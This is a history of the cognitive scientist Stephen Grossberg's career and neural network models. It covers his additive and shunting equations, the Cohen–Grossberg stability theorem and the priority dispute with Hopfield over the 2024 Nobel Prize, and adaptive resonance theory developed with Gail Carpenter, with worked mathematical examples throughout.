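# Stephen Grossberg: his career and work in neural networks

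## Student years and the first equations, 1957 to 1967

Stephen Grossberg (born 1939) is an American cognitive scientist and mathematician who spent most of his career at Boston University. He models the brain with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity in a system is changing. Neuroscientists still use several of the equations he published in the late 1960s. His best-known work, adaptive resonance theory (1976), concerns how a brain or a machine can keep learning without erasing what it has already learned.

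Grossberg dates the start of his work on neural networks to 1957–58, when he entered Dartmouth College in New Hampshire at 17. The fullest account of his student years is an interview he gave in July 1993, which Anderson and Rosenfeld published in *Talking Nets* (1998), an oral history of the field. The interview is vivid but partisan, since by then Grossberg felt that others had received credit for several of his ideas. Documents from the time are fewer and drier, and they cover his fellowships better than his equations.

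### The field in 1957

A neural network is a set of simple units, modelled loosely on nerve cells, that influence one another through weighted connections. A larger weight means a stronger influence, and the network learns by changing its weights.

Several people had worked on such systems before Grossberg reached college. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described units that are either on or off. At each time step, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learns to sort patterns into classes by adjusting its weights; Rosenblatt (1962) set out the theory at book length. Also in 1957, Keffer Hartline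 and Floyd Ratliff published equations for how neighbouring cells in the horseshoe crab's eye inhibit one another.

Grossberg says he knew of none of this. In his 2025 review, *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks for Perception, Learning, Cognition*, he writes that he heard of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron only years later and was also unaware of Dartmouth's 1956 summer project on artificial intelligence. He is claiming that he started independently, which doesn't require him to have been first. What he had read as a freshman can't be verified, but the claim is plausible for someone who started from a psychology textbook.

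### A puzzle about lists

Grossberg started from data in Psychology 1, the introductory course. In a serial learning experiment, a person sees a list of items one at a time and tries to guess each item before it appears, repeating the list until the guesses are right. People make more errors in the middle of the list than at either end, a pattern psychologists call the bowed serial position curve. This is unexpected because earlier items interfere with later ones, which should make errors increase steadily toward the end.

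The length of the rest between runs through the list also affects how many errors people make. In the classic data that Grossberg's review describes, with items two seconds apart, lengthening the rest from 6 to 126 seconds sharply reduced errors in the middle of the list. The same happened with items four seconds apart, and the slower pace produced fewer errors overall. This seemed paradoxical to Grossberg because the rest comes after the items yet changes how well people learn them, as if events could act backward in time.

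If the response to an item outlasts the item itself, nothing has to travel backward. Suppose each item sets off activity that takes some seconds to fade. While it fades, more items arrive, and the learner links that item to all of them, the wrong successors as well as the right one. Few items are active at the start of the list, so few wrong links form. By the middle, many are active together, and the wrong links compete with the right ones. No new items arrive during the rest after the list ends, so the last items pick up fewer wrong successors than they would have if the list had gone on.

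This explanation requires both activity that fades within seconds (Grossberg's short-term memory trace) and a connection that changes slowly and lasts (the long-term memory trace, or weight). It also requires connections in both directions between each pair of items, because people who practise saying B after A become more likely to say A when they see B.

Grossberg told Anderson and Rosenfeld that he first tried stimulus sampling theory, the psychologist William Estes's account of learning as a change in probabilities from trial to trial. The resulting formula was pages long and meant nothing to him. He noticed the fast and slow rates in the data only after this attempt. He says he knew no neurophysiology until friends preparing for medical school told him about cell bodies, axons and synapses, and he saw that his model already had a counterpart for each.

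Grossberg told this tidy story decades afterwards, but the connection with list learning dates back to at least 1968. The publication list on his page *Stephen Grossberg* includes a 1968 mathematical paper on list learning and "On the serial learning of lists", from 1969.

### The additive model and the learning law

In the notation of Grossberg's lecture *20 Years of Neural Networks* (2007), the additive model reads:

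dx_i/dt = −A_i·x_i + Σ_k f(x_k)·B_ki·w_ki + I_i

Here x_i is the activity of unit i, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that activity changes. The first term on the right makes the activity decay at a rate set by A_i. In the second term, f(x_k) is the signal that unit k sends when its activity is x_k, B_ki is the fixed strength of the path from k to i, and w_ki is the path's weight, which learning changes. The sign Σ_k means adding up these contributions from every unit k. The last term, I_i, is input from outside the network. The function f is usually nonlinear. For instance, it may stay at zero until the activity passes a threshold.

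A second equation governs the weights:

dw_ki/dt = g(x_k)·[h(x_i) − w_ki]

The factor g(x_k) acts as a gate. When the sending unit k is silent, g is zero and the weight doesn't change, so the network neither learns nor forgets on that path. When k is active, the weight moves toward h(x_i), a measure of how active the receiving unit is. If g = 1 and h = 0.6, a weight of 0.2 rises at a rate of 0.4, while a weight of 0.9 falls at a rate of 0.3. If g and h stay constant, the gap between w and h shrinks exponentially from any starting value. A small g makes learning slow compared with the rise and fall of activity.

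Grossberg disagrees with Hebb mainly over whether a connection's weight can fall as well as rise. In *Recurrent neural networks*, Grossberg (2013) argues that Hebb's postulate only lets connections grow, so enough learning would drive every weight to its maximum and erase the stored pattern. This is a fair objection to Hebb's wording, but it applies less to the many later "Hebbian" rules that include decay or some limit on the total weight.

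The nearest rival to Grossberg's pair of equations was the activity equation in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, as given in Grossberg's 2013 article. It also runs in continuous time, with a decay term and a weighted sum of signals, but its signals are all-or-none, and Rosenblatt separated activity from learning to keep the analysis manageable. Grossberg's system was new in that the signals can be graded and the weights help to drive the activities while the activities are changing the weights. This made the system more lifelike and much harder to solve.

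If Grossberg had his equations in 1957–58, he was years ahead of Rosenblatt's book, but the earliest item on his publication list is from 1964.

### Keeping activity within bounds

The additive model has a weakness. A unit that receives only a steady input I settles at I/A, so a tenfold larger input gives tenfold larger activity, with no ceiling. Real cells have limits. The shunting model builds them in:

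dx_i/dt = −A·x_i + (B − x_i)·(excitation) − (x_i + D)·(inhibition)

Excitation and inhibition each stand for outside input plus the weighted signals from other units. B, which earlier stood for a path strength, is now the upper limit of activity, and −D is the lower limit. As x_i approaches B, the factor B − x_i shrinks toward zero, so further excitation has less effect. Inhibition likewise has less effect as x_i approaches −D. The equation's form comes from the membrane equation that physiologists use for the voltage of a single nerve cell.

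Limits create a problem of their own. If every unit is pressed against its ceiling, the differences between them vanish, and with them the pattern. Grossberg's answer is competition. Let each input I_i excite its own unit and inhibit all the others, and set the lower limit at zero:

dx_i/dt = −A·x_i + (B − x_i)·I_i − x_i·(sum of the other inputs)

When the activity has settled, dx_i/dt is zero. Collecting the terms in x_i gives 0 = B·I_i − (A + ΣI)·x_i, where ΣI is the sum of all the inputs, and therefore

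x_i = B·I_i/(A + ΣI)

With A = B = 1, inputs of 2 and 8 give 2/11 and 8/11. Multiplying both inputs by ten gives 20/101 and 80/101. The table compares these values with those for the additive model and for a shunting model without competition.

| Inputs | Additive model | Shunting, no competition | Shunting with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 0.67 and 0.89 | 0.18 and 0.73 |
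| 20 and 80 | 20 and 80 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.20 and 0.79 |

Competition keeps the second unit exactly four times as active as the first as the inputs grow, while the total activity rises from 0.91 to 0.99 but never reaches 1. Without competition, the two units become almost equally active once the inputs are strong. The eye also has to preserve proportions when a scene brightens, because the light from every surface increases but the proportions between surfaces, which carry the information, stay the same.

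Grossberg dates both models to his freshman year, but he named only the additive one when he described that year to Anderson and Rosenfeld. The analysis of saturation came later, and in the 2007 lecture he dated it to 1968 to 1973.

### Dartmouth on paper

Grossberg recalls becoming Dartmouth's first joint major in psychology and mathematics. He needed the mathematics because he could write down his equations but not prove anything about them. Two professors, the mathematician John Kemeny and the psychologist Albert Hastorf, encouraged him, though he doubts that either really understood the work. By his account, they trusted him because he had excellent grades, and they tried to steer him toward people who could judge the work.

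Dated records begin in 1960, when Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Senior Fellows* listed Grossberg among seven juniors who would spend their final year on a project of their own, without regular classes or examinations. Each had to consult a faculty adviser and write a comprehensive paper. Grossberg's topic was "An Analysis of Contemporary Psychological Theory". According to Grossberg, the thesis he wrote that year introduced the additive model and applied it to a large body of data on verbal learning. The announced topic is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it, and his publication list omits the thesis. A copy would be the best available test of his dating, because it would predate both his 1964 monograph and Rosenblatt's book.

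The following spring's announcements show him changing fields, at least on paper. In April Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Woodrow Wilson Fellows* (1961) put him down for psychology. By June, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An Impressive List of Honors* (1961), he had given up that award for a National Science Foundation fellowship in mathematics at Stanford University. This fits his explanation that psychology departments had no place for a full-time theorist, so he would take a doctorate in mathematics and stay close to the psychologists. (He also remembers finishing first in his class. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Senior Valedictorian* (1961) names another student, Harris McKee, but the committee weighed character and campus leadership along with grades, so the memory may still be accurate.)

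### Stanford, 1961 to 1964

Stanford was a sensible choice because William Estes, Patrick Suppes, Richard Atkinson and Gordon Bower were there, working on Grossberg's own subject. A 1964 technical report by Calfee, Atkinson and Shelton, for example, is titled *Mathematical Models for Verbal Learning*. Two of Grossberg's Dartmouth classmates went to Stanford for psychology in the same year.

Grossberg found the experience a great disappointment. He says he gave Suppes one manuscript after another, and Suppes never read them. Estes was so quiet, and Grossberg so shy, that they hardly talked, although Grossberg thought he could explain why Estes's theory worked when it did, because ratios of weights in his networks behaved much like Estes's probabilities. He does not blame Estes, whose group was still struggling to win over experimental psychologists and had little reason to take up a student's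 nonlinear differential equations. Grossberg's recollections of the period are not entirely consistent, since he describes both handing over papers throughout his coursework and doing no network research for the first year and a half.

A simulation might have persuaded people whom Grossberg's arguments had not. He asked one of the best programmers at Stanford's computation center to run the model and compute its distribution of errors, but the programmer failed. In 1993 Grossberg gave no particular reason for the failure. In his farewell editorial for the journal *Neural Networks*, *Towards building a neural networks community* (2010), he blamed the computers of the day, which had trouble with large networks whose units interact over long distances and whose weights keep changing. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited to Grossberg's recollection of one programmer's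 failure.

Grossberg took ninety credits of graduate mathematics at Stanford and left with a master's degree. He had lost the renewal of his national fellowship because of a misaddressed letter, and Stanford paid for his last year.

### Rockefeller, 1964 to 1967

Grossberg moved to the Rockefeller Institute in New York, a research institution organised into laboratories, with no required courses. His mentors were the mathematicians Mark Kac and Gian-Carlo Rota. Kac worked on statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of a system from that of its many parts. Rota also taught philosophy. Students without a laboratory chief were vulnerable at the institute, and Rota became what Grossberg called his "protector".

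Every student wrote a first-year project, and Grossberg's, *The Theory of Embedding Fields with Applications to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, was about 500 pages long. "Embedding fields" was his early name for his networks. His 1972 paper *Pattern Learning by Functional-Differential Neural Networks with Arbitrary Path Weights* explains the embedding field method, which is to start from a short list of psychological postulates, find the smallest system of equations compatible with them, then refine the postulates and repeat. The equations are "functional-differential", meaning that the rate of change can depend on past states as well as the present one, since signals take time to travel.

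The monograph is the earliest work on Grossberg's publication list, where it is dated 1964. He later cited it as a source for the shunting model. He says he also predicted in it that the cerebellum learns at the synapses between its parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. Many neuroscientists credit that idea to David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971). Grossberg formally published his version in 1969, so his priority over Marr depends on the monograph.

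His professors arranged to mail it, with a covering letter, to 125 laboratories, including those of David Hubel, Stephen Kuffler and Eric Kandel. In a later review, Grossberg gave the number as one hundred. He remembers that nobody seemed ready to understand it. Busy physiologists might have put it aside because it was 500 pages long, came from a first-year student, and used mathematics that few biologists could read.

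Grossberg turned parts of the monograph into ten papers and submitted them to the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, which rejected them all. Robert Rosen, one of the people who received them there, told him years later that a single paper would probably have been accepted. Only Grossberg's recollection supports this account, but his publication list shows that the same journal had published his work by 1969. He often says that his results took ten years to get published. The earliest submission he dates was in 1964–65, so most of that decade may have passed before any editor saw the equations.

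For his doctorate, Grossberg proved theorems about the long-run behavior of the additive model, which he treated as a content-addressable memory, one that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or noisy version of it. In a simple case, this behavior follows directly from the learning law. Suppose that unit k is active while two other units hold activities of 0.2 and 0.8, and let h(x) = x. The weights from k to those units then approach 0.2 and 0.8, whatever their starting values. Later, activity in k alone sends out signals in the ratio of one to four, and the network reproduces the pattern. This argument fails when every unit connects to every other, because the activities that shape the weights now depend on those same weights. Grossberg's limit theorems establish conditions under which the ratios still settle, and his oscillation theorems describe how they can fluctuate before they do.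 The results are global, meaning that they do not require the network to start close to its final state.

Grossberg thinks these were the first global theorems of their kind. They are one reason he was later angry that other scientists named the additive model after the physicist John Hopfield. By his account, some Rockefeller professors refused to believe the proofs until Stanislaw Ulam's group at Los Alamos, which had a large enough computer, ran the equations and saw the networks behave as the theorems predicted, though he names no report of those runs.

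Grossberg took his doctorate in 1967 and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Norman Levinson, a mathematician there and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, submitted a series of Grossberg's notes to the academy's *Proceedings*. The first, "Nonlinear difference-differential equations in prediction and learning theory", appeared that year. Two more followed in 1968, along with two papers on "global ratio limit theorems" in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*.

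## MIT, Boston University and the dispute over the Hopfield model

In 1967 the electrical engineering and applied mathematics departments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each offered Grossberg an assistant professorship. He chose mathematics, partly because Gian-Carlo Rota was returning there from Rockefeller. He later thought this was a mistake, because engineering held most of the power at MIT.

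### Two refusals of tenure

Norman Levinson, who was submitting Grossberg's notes to the *Proceedings*, and his wife, Fagi, looked after him in his first years at MIT. Grossberg told Anderson and Rosenfeld that he published about forty papers in his first few years. MIT promoted him to associate professor after one year, he won a Sloan fellowship, and he had a verbal promise of a full professorship.

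Then a recession came, and MIT began refusing tenure to people who would earlier have received it. Some colleagues also considered Grossberg controversial. When the department asked him for referees, he naively named about fifty people across psychology, neuroscience and mathematics. Some replied that he was a genius who deserved a Nobel Prize, and others asked who he thought he was, trying to model the mind. To break the deadlock, the department wrote to James Lighthill, who held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge and had just written a scathing report on artificial intelligence. Grossberg suspects that some colleagues hoped Lighthill's reply would end his chances. Lighthill sent three or four pages of strong praise, saying that Grossberg was doing what AI researchers should have done. MIT still denied him tenure. Grossberg says he has seen the letters, because colleagues upset by the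 decision wanted him to know how favorable most of the letters were.

Boston University created a professorship of mathematics for Grossberg through the office of its president, John Silber, but tenure had to wait until Silber returned from Europe. By then there was a new dean, who disliked professorships created in this way and asked Grossberg to wait two years for a full review. Two years later that dean had left. His successor, who had supported Grossberg's tenure while serving as a vice president, dismissed him on the grounds that the mathematics department was too big. Grossberg appealed to Silber, who eventually telephoned several people about him, apologised and gave him tenure. The dispute took about six months.

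Grossberg dates his tenure to 1975, which fits poorly with the rest of his account. Lighthill's report dates from 1972 and was published in 1973, so his letter can hardly be earlier than 1972. After the refusal, Grossberg spent an extra year at MIT, two years waiting in Boston and six months on the appeal, which puts his tenure in about 1976 at the earliest. If the recession was the one that began in late 1973, his tenure came later still. He may have been thinking of the year he changed universities, but confirming the date would require a dated university record.

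### From winners to a theorem

During the 1970s Grossberg tried to work out which competitive networks, those whose units inhibit one another, eventually settle down. Wunsch (2019), in *Admiring the Great Mountain*, an editorial for Grossberg's eightieth birthday, describes his "Method of Jumps". The method tracks which unit is winning and records a jump whenever the lead changes. Networks whose jumps form a cycle tend to keep oscillating, while the others tend to settle. In 1978 Grossberg used this method to prove that a large class of networks, in which all the units receive the same overall inhibition, always settles.

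Grossberg conjectured that networks also settle if the inhibition between each pair of units is equally strong in both directions. He and Michael Cohen, his collaborator at Boston University, tried and failed to derive this from Grossberg's earlier theorems. In the process they found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as a system runs, and used it to prove the conjecture directly.

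### The Cohen–Grossberg theorem

Cohen and Grossberg (1983) studied systems of the form

dx_i/dt = a_i(x_i)·[b_i(x_i) − Σ_j c_ij·d_j(x_j)]

Here x_i is the activity of unit i, and the factor a_i affects how fast the unit responds. The function b_i covers influences on the unit other than inhibition by the network, such as decay, outside input and self-excitation. Unit j sends the signal d_j(x_j), which inhibits unit i with strength c_ij. Additive and shunting networks both fit this form, as do the Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species.

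The main conditions are that c_ij equals c_ji and is never negative, that a_i is positive whenever x_i is positive, and that d_j is never negative and never decreases as x_j grows. Some technical conditions keep the activities positive and bounded. The Lyapunov function is

V = −Σ_i ∫ b_i(s)·d_i′(s) ds + ½ Σ_j Σ_k c_jk·d_j(x_j)·d_k(x_k)

where each integral runs from 0 to x_i, and d_i′ is the slope of d_i. To see how V changes over time, first find how it changes when only x_i moves. The integral contributes −b_i·d_i′. In the double sum, x_i appears once through the inhibition that unit i receives and once through the inhibition it sends out. Because the connections are symmetric, these two contributions are equal, and they cancel the factor of one half. This gives

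∂V/∂x_i = −d_i′·[b_i − Σ_k c_ik·d_k]

The bracket is the same one that appears in the equation for dx_i/dt. Multiplying by dx_i/dt and adding over all the units therefore produces a square:

dV/dt = −Σ_i a_i·d_i′·[b_i − Σ_k c_ik·d_k]²

The factors a_i and d_i′ and the squared term are never negative, so V never increases. V also can't fall without limit, because the activities stay within bounds. The network must therefore approach states in which V no longer changes. If every d_i rises strictly, these are resting states, where no activity changes. Signals with thresholds need a further argument, because d_i′ is zero below the threshold and x_i can then change without changing V. Cohen and Grossberg proved that such networks still settle for almost all choices of the connection strengths, under mild further conditions.

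A small example shows how this produces a content-addressable memory. Take two units with a_i = x_i, b_i = 3 − x_i and d_i = x_i, each inhibiting the other with strength 2:

dx_1/dt = x_1·(3 − x_1 − 2x_2)

dx_2/dt = x_2·(3 − x_2 − 2x_1)

The stable resting states are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which serve as the two memories. If the network starts at (2, 1), a blurred version of (3, 0), V falls from −2.5 to −4.5 as the network moves to (3, 0). If it starts at (1, 2), it moves to (0, 3) instead, so the starting pattern determines which memory the network restores.

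The guarantee requires symmetric connections. Cohen and Grossberg gave the example of three competitors that each have an advantage over one rival and a disadvantage against the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. With inhibition of 1.06 in one direction and 0.95 in the other, the connections are almost symmetric, yet the system oscillates forever from almost every starting point. But the result holds for a very wide range of symmetric connection strengths, so slow learning that preserves the symmetry won't stop a network from settling. Cohen and Grossberg called this property absolute stability. They did not give a method for choosing connections to store a particular set of patterns.

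### What Hopfield added

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, offered such a recipe. In the network that Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described, the units are on (V_i = 1) or off (V_i = 0), like those of McCulloch and Pitts, but they update one at a time at random moments. Unit i switches on if its total input, Σ_j T_ij·V_j, is positive and off if it is negative. When the weights T_ij are symmetric, each switch lowers the energy

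E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j T_ij·V_i·V_j

or leaves it unchanged, so the network ends in a stable state. Physicists already used the same expression for the energy of interacting atomic magnets.

The model stores a set of patterns by setting each weight T_ij to the sum of (2V_i − 1)·(2V_j − 1) over the patterns. The weight between two units is therefore positive if they usually have the same value and negative if they usually differ. Storing the single pattern 1 0 1, for example, gives T_12 = −1, T_13 = 1 and T_23 = −1. If the network starts from the damaged pattern 1 0 0, unit 3 receives a total input of 1 and switches on, which restores the pattern and lowers E from 0 to −1. Hopfield took the rule for setting the weights from earlier work by the physicist Leon Cooper and others.

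Hopfield also tested how reliably the network recalled stored patterns. With 100 units, it nearly always recalled five random patterns exactly. With fifteen patterns, about half settled with fewer than five errors and the rest ended up far from the stored pattern. He concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall becomes badly unreliable. When he started a network of 30 units and five stored patterns with up to five units wrong, it reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. The network still mostly settled when he made the weights randomly asymmetric, so although asymmetry can break the guarantee that it will settle in carefully chosen cases, it may do little harm in typical ones.

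Critics doubted that a memory made of on-off units would work in real neurons or circuits. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, answered them with a continuous version:

C_i·du_i/dt = Σ_j T_ij·g_j(u_j) − u_i/R_i + I_i

This is Grossberg's additive model with fixed weights. The activity is now u_i, the signal function is g_j, and C_i and R_i are the capacitance and resistance of a cell or an amplifier. Hopfield supplied an energy function for the model and showed that as g_j becomes steeper, the stable states approach those of the on-off network. He also showed how to build the network from amplifiers, capacitors and resistors. He acknowledged that many general theorems about stability already existed, citing a 1973 paper by Grossberg among others. He wrote that the importance of his own system was "not merely its stability" but its correspondence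 with the on-off network, which connected it with elementary computing devices.

### Which model contains which

The Cohen–Grossberg system becomes Hopfield's 1984 equation when a_i = 1/C_i, b_i(x) = I_i − x/R_i, c_ij = −T_ij and d_j = g_j. The same substitutions turn V into Hopfield's energy function. The formula Cohen and Grossberg published in 1983 therefore includes the one Hopfield published in 1984.

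The theorem as printed doesn't quite cover Hopfield's memory, because Cohen and Grossberg assumed that c_ij is never negative, so different units can only inhibit one another. Hopfield needed weights of both signs, and his storage rule produces both. Cohen and Grossberg closed their paper by listing networks in which units also excite one another as an unsolved case, and Hopfield's is a simple network of that kind. The theorem is easy to extend to his network, because the calculation of dV/dt doesn't depend on the sign of c_ij and Hopfield's signals are bounded anyway.

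The 1982 network is more distantly related, since its units jump between two values at random moments while the Cohen–Grossberg system changes smoothly. Chow and Karimipanah (2019) don't mention this difference in *Before and beyond the Wilson-Cowan equations*, where they write that people rarely acknowledge that Hopfield's discovery was a special case of the Cohen–Grossberg theorem and that much other work preceded it. They are right that the models belong to the same mathematical family. However, a special case can still be a discovery if it adds something to the general result, and Hopfield added a storage rule and an estimate of capacity, which are both absent from Cohen and Grossberg's 1983 paper.

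Chow and Karimipanah's history also weakens any claim by Grossberg to sole credit for the additive model. J. S. Griffith had derived a version for uniform connections by 1965, before Grossberg's first paper on the subject. Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan's 1972 equations are equivalent to the additive model when the input is constant and cells need no recovery time after firing.

### The order of events

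Grossberg has given two dates for the Lyapunov function. In 1993 he told Anderson and Rosenfeld that he and Cohen found it in 1981. In October 2024, in an exchange on a mailing list for computational neuroscientists titled *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he said they had tried to submit the paper to the *Journal of Cybernetics* in 1980. By his account, the journal stopped publishing that year, the manuscript got lost, and they resubmitted it elsewhere in 1982.

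| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967–72 | Grossberg publishes the additive model and theorems about it |
| 1980 | Cohen and Grossberg first submit their paper (Grossberg in 2024) |
| 1981 | They find the Lyapunov function (Grossberg in 1993) |
| 15 January 1982 | Hopfield submits his paper on the on-off network |
| April 1982 | Hopfield's paper appears |
| 1 August 1982 | A journal receives Cohen and Grossberg's paper |
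| September/October 1983 | Cohen and Grossberg's paper appears |
| 13 February 1984 | Hopfield submits his paper on the continuous network |
| May 1984 | The second Hopfield paper appears |

Cohen and Grossberg can't have submitted the proof a year before finding it, so either the 1980 manuscript lacked the Lyapunov function or at least one of Grossberg's dates is wrong. The published paper gives only the August 1982 date and an April 1983 revision date. A copy of the 1980 manuscript or a letter from the journal would support Grossberg's later account. Without one, the documents show that Grossberg published the additive model well before Hopfield, that Hopfield was first to publish an energy function for a memory network of on-off units, and that Cohen and Grossberg published the continuous version about seven months before Hopfield did.

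### The 2024 Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. Two weeks later Grossberg wrote to the mailing list that the two men had received it for models they "did not discover". He cited his own papers on the additive model and the 1983 theorem in his case against Hopfield. He added that someone had told him Hopfield knew of his work before publishing the 1984 paper "without citation". This complaint is too broad. Hopfield did cite Grossberg's 1973 paper, though not the Cohen–Grossberg paper or the early papers on the additive model.

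Sara Solla, a physicist who studies neural networks, replied that Grossberg had ignored Hopfield's 1982 paper, which was in print months before the journal received Cohen and Grossberg's. She added that Hopfield's paper had 27,946 citations and theirs had 3,344. Grossberg answered that he had first written the post for a website with a strict word limit. He argued that the 1982 equation was a variant of the McCulloch–Pitts model and that its energy function was a discrete version of the one for the additive model. He remarked of the citations that discovery and marketing are different things. Solla replied that "82" takes no more characters than "84", and that nobody could verify either the lost submission or what someone had told him about Hopfield.

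Solla makes the stronger argument about dates. Grossberg is right that citations measure influence, not priority. His comparison with McCulloch and Pitts is fair for the units, and Hopfield made it himself in 1982, but it leaves out the energy function and the use of stable states as memories.

The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) credited Hopfield with the 1982 memory model, the 1984 continuous model and later work on optimisation. It cited earlier research on recurrent networks, including papers by Shun-ichi Amari and William Little, but did not mention Grossberg in its history of the field. The omission matters because the committee singled out the continuous model for praise. James Bower, a neurobiologist who knew Hopfield, defended the award on the same mailing list. In *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, Bower (2024)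 argued that Hopfield's work had revived interest in neural networks and that he deserved extra credit for never having campaigned for the prize. Bower also recalled, with some irony, that Grossberg used to email colleagues to claim precedence.

Grossberg's case against Hinton concerned backpropagation, the method of training a network by passing its output error backward to adjust every weight. He said Amari, Paul Werbos and David Parker had developed it before Hinton and his co-authors published their version in 1986. He had known Werbos since his own years at MIT, when Werbos was struggling to get his Harvard thesis accepted. According to Anderson and Rosenfeld's interview, Grossberg advised Werbos to work out examples to show people how the model worked.

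Solla objected that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation, and Grossberg agreed. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others from 1983 to 1985, is a network whose units switch at random, with probabilities that make low-energy states the most likely. Extra "hidden" units help it learn how often different patterns occur. But the prize citation names no model, and the Nobel Committee for Physics discussed both the Boltzmann machine and backpropagation. The committee had already accepted part of Grossberg's objection. It wrote that Hinton and his co-authors had "reinvented" backpropagation, citing earlier work by Werbos and Seppo Linnainmaa, and gave them more credit for showing what networks with hidden units could learn.

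On the Boltzmann machine, Grossberg pointed to statistical models that his doctoral student James Williamson had developed and that Grossberg considered free of the problems of deep learning. Solla replied that Williamson's papers dated from 1996 and 1997, more than a decade after the Boltzmann machine.

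## Adaptive resonance theory and the work with Gail Carpenter

In 1976 Grossberg published a two-part paper on how a network can sort inputs into categories without a teacher. The first part built on a 1973 model by Christoph von der Malsburg, in which units compete to respond to each input and the winner's weights then move toward that input. As Grossberg told Anderson and Rosenfeld, he proved that this kind of learning is stable when the inputs form few clusters compared with the number of category units. He also found that when the inputs were dense and their character changed over time, new learning could erase old memories.

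A neural network can lose earlier learning when it is trained on something new, a problem researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a unit's weights shift toward the inputs it has responded to recently. If a different kind of input starts to activate the same unit, the unit stops representing the first kind. Slower learning delays this loss, but then the network can't learn much from a single experience. Grossberg called this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma.

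His solution came from a model he had published in 1975 of how animals learn which events predict rewards and punishments. In the model, feedback between the representations of events and of emotions focused attention on the events that mattered, and a mismatch set off a search for events that the animal had been ignoring. He realised that the same process could protect categories. In the second part of the 1976 paper, he introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART), in which learning occurs when an input and a learned expectation match well enough to sustain each other.

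### Match, reset and search

In *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (1986), Carpenter and Grossberg describe a network with one level of feature units and one of category units. An input switches on the units for its features. These send signals through learned weights to the category units, which compete until one wins. The winner sends signals back through a second set of weights, which hold the category's expectation, or template. Feature units that receive both the input and the expectation stay active, and the others switch off.

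A feature unit needs two of three signals to switch on: the input, the expectation, and a general boost that is available only while no category is active. An expectation alone can therefore prepare the network to detect a yellow banana, but it can't switch on the units for the banana's features.

The input also excites a separate part of the network, the orienting subsystem, which active feature units inhibit. If the comparison silences too many feature units, the inhibition becomes too weak to keep the orienting subsystem from sending a burst that switches off the winning category for as long as the input lasts. The original features then become active again, another category wins, and the comparison repeats. This search happens too fast for the weights to change. If the match is good enough, there is no burst, and the two levels keep exciting each other long enough for learning to occur.

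Vigilance sets how closely an input must match a category's template. For binary inputs, *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) defines the match as the number of features that the input and template share, divided by the number in the input. Suppose the input is 11100, meaning that the first three of five features are present, and the template is 11000. They share two of the input's three features, so the match is 2/3. The network accepts the category if vigilance is 0.6, but at 0.8 it rejects the category and continues the search. If no established category passes, an unused unit takes the input. Its template starts as 11111, which matches any input perfectly, and becomes 11100 after learning.

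When a category accepts an input, its template keeps only the features it shares with that input. A template can lose features but never regain them, so a template of five features can change at most five times, and learning must eventually stabilize.

The templates are guaranteed to stop changing eventually, but an input can lose its first category before they do. Suppose a network with vigilance set to 0.8 learns 11100 and then receives 11000. Both of the new input's features are in the template, so the match is 1, and the template shrinks to 11000. If 11100 now returns, its match is only 2/3, and the network has to put it in a new category.

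### Gail Carpenter and ART 1

Carpenter trained as a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin. Her doctoral thesis, which IEEE's biography *Gail Carpenter* dates to 1974, concerned equations for nerve impulses, the electrical pulses that travel along nerve fibres. In the following years she generalised the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard model of these pulses, and worked out the patterns of bursts that a typical neuron can produce. This was good preparation for ART, which also uses nonlinear differential equations in which some quantities change much faster than others.

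Carpenter joined MIT's applied mathematics department during Grossberg's last year there. In *Gail Carpenter*, a profile for her old school, she writes that she has been in Boston since 1974. If she went straight to MIT, Grossberg's tenure at Boston University came no earlier than about 1977. Carpenter later taught at Northeastern University and then joined him at Boston University. They married in 1979.

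Grossberg introduced the theory alone, but the main algorithms are joint work with Carpenter, who is the first author of the papers on ART 1, ARTMAP and fuzzy ARTMAP. A summary of one of her National Science Foundation grants in the Grantome database describes a plan to analyse networks that form their own categories and to translate them into machine designs. It is hard to divide the credit for the joint papers more precisely.

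ART 1, published in 1987, is a fully specified algorithm for binary inputs. According to Wunsch, the 1987 paper proved theorems about how the network learns, recognises and predicts. The network has a useful property called direct access, which means that after learning has settled, a familiar input activates its category without any search, however many categories there are. Carpenter and Grossberg followed ART 1 with ART 2, which accepts graded inputs, and then ART 3.

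### Learning from mistakes

ART 1 receives no feedback on whether its categories are useful. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991) added this feedback in *ARTMAP*. Their system contains one ART network for inputs and another for the right answers, and it learns which input categories go with which answers. They give the example of someone who recognises bananas mainly by shape, then bites into a green one and finds that it tastes different. Because colour now matters, the person forms a new category for green bananas and keeps the old one for bananas in general.

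ARTMAP does this by adjusting vigilance. If the input 11100 activates the category with template 11000 and the network gives the wrong answer, vigilance rises to just above 2/3. The category then fails the test, and the search continues until the network finds or creates a category with the right answer. Vigilance returns to its baseline before the next input, so the network makes finer distinctions only where broader categories have led to errors.

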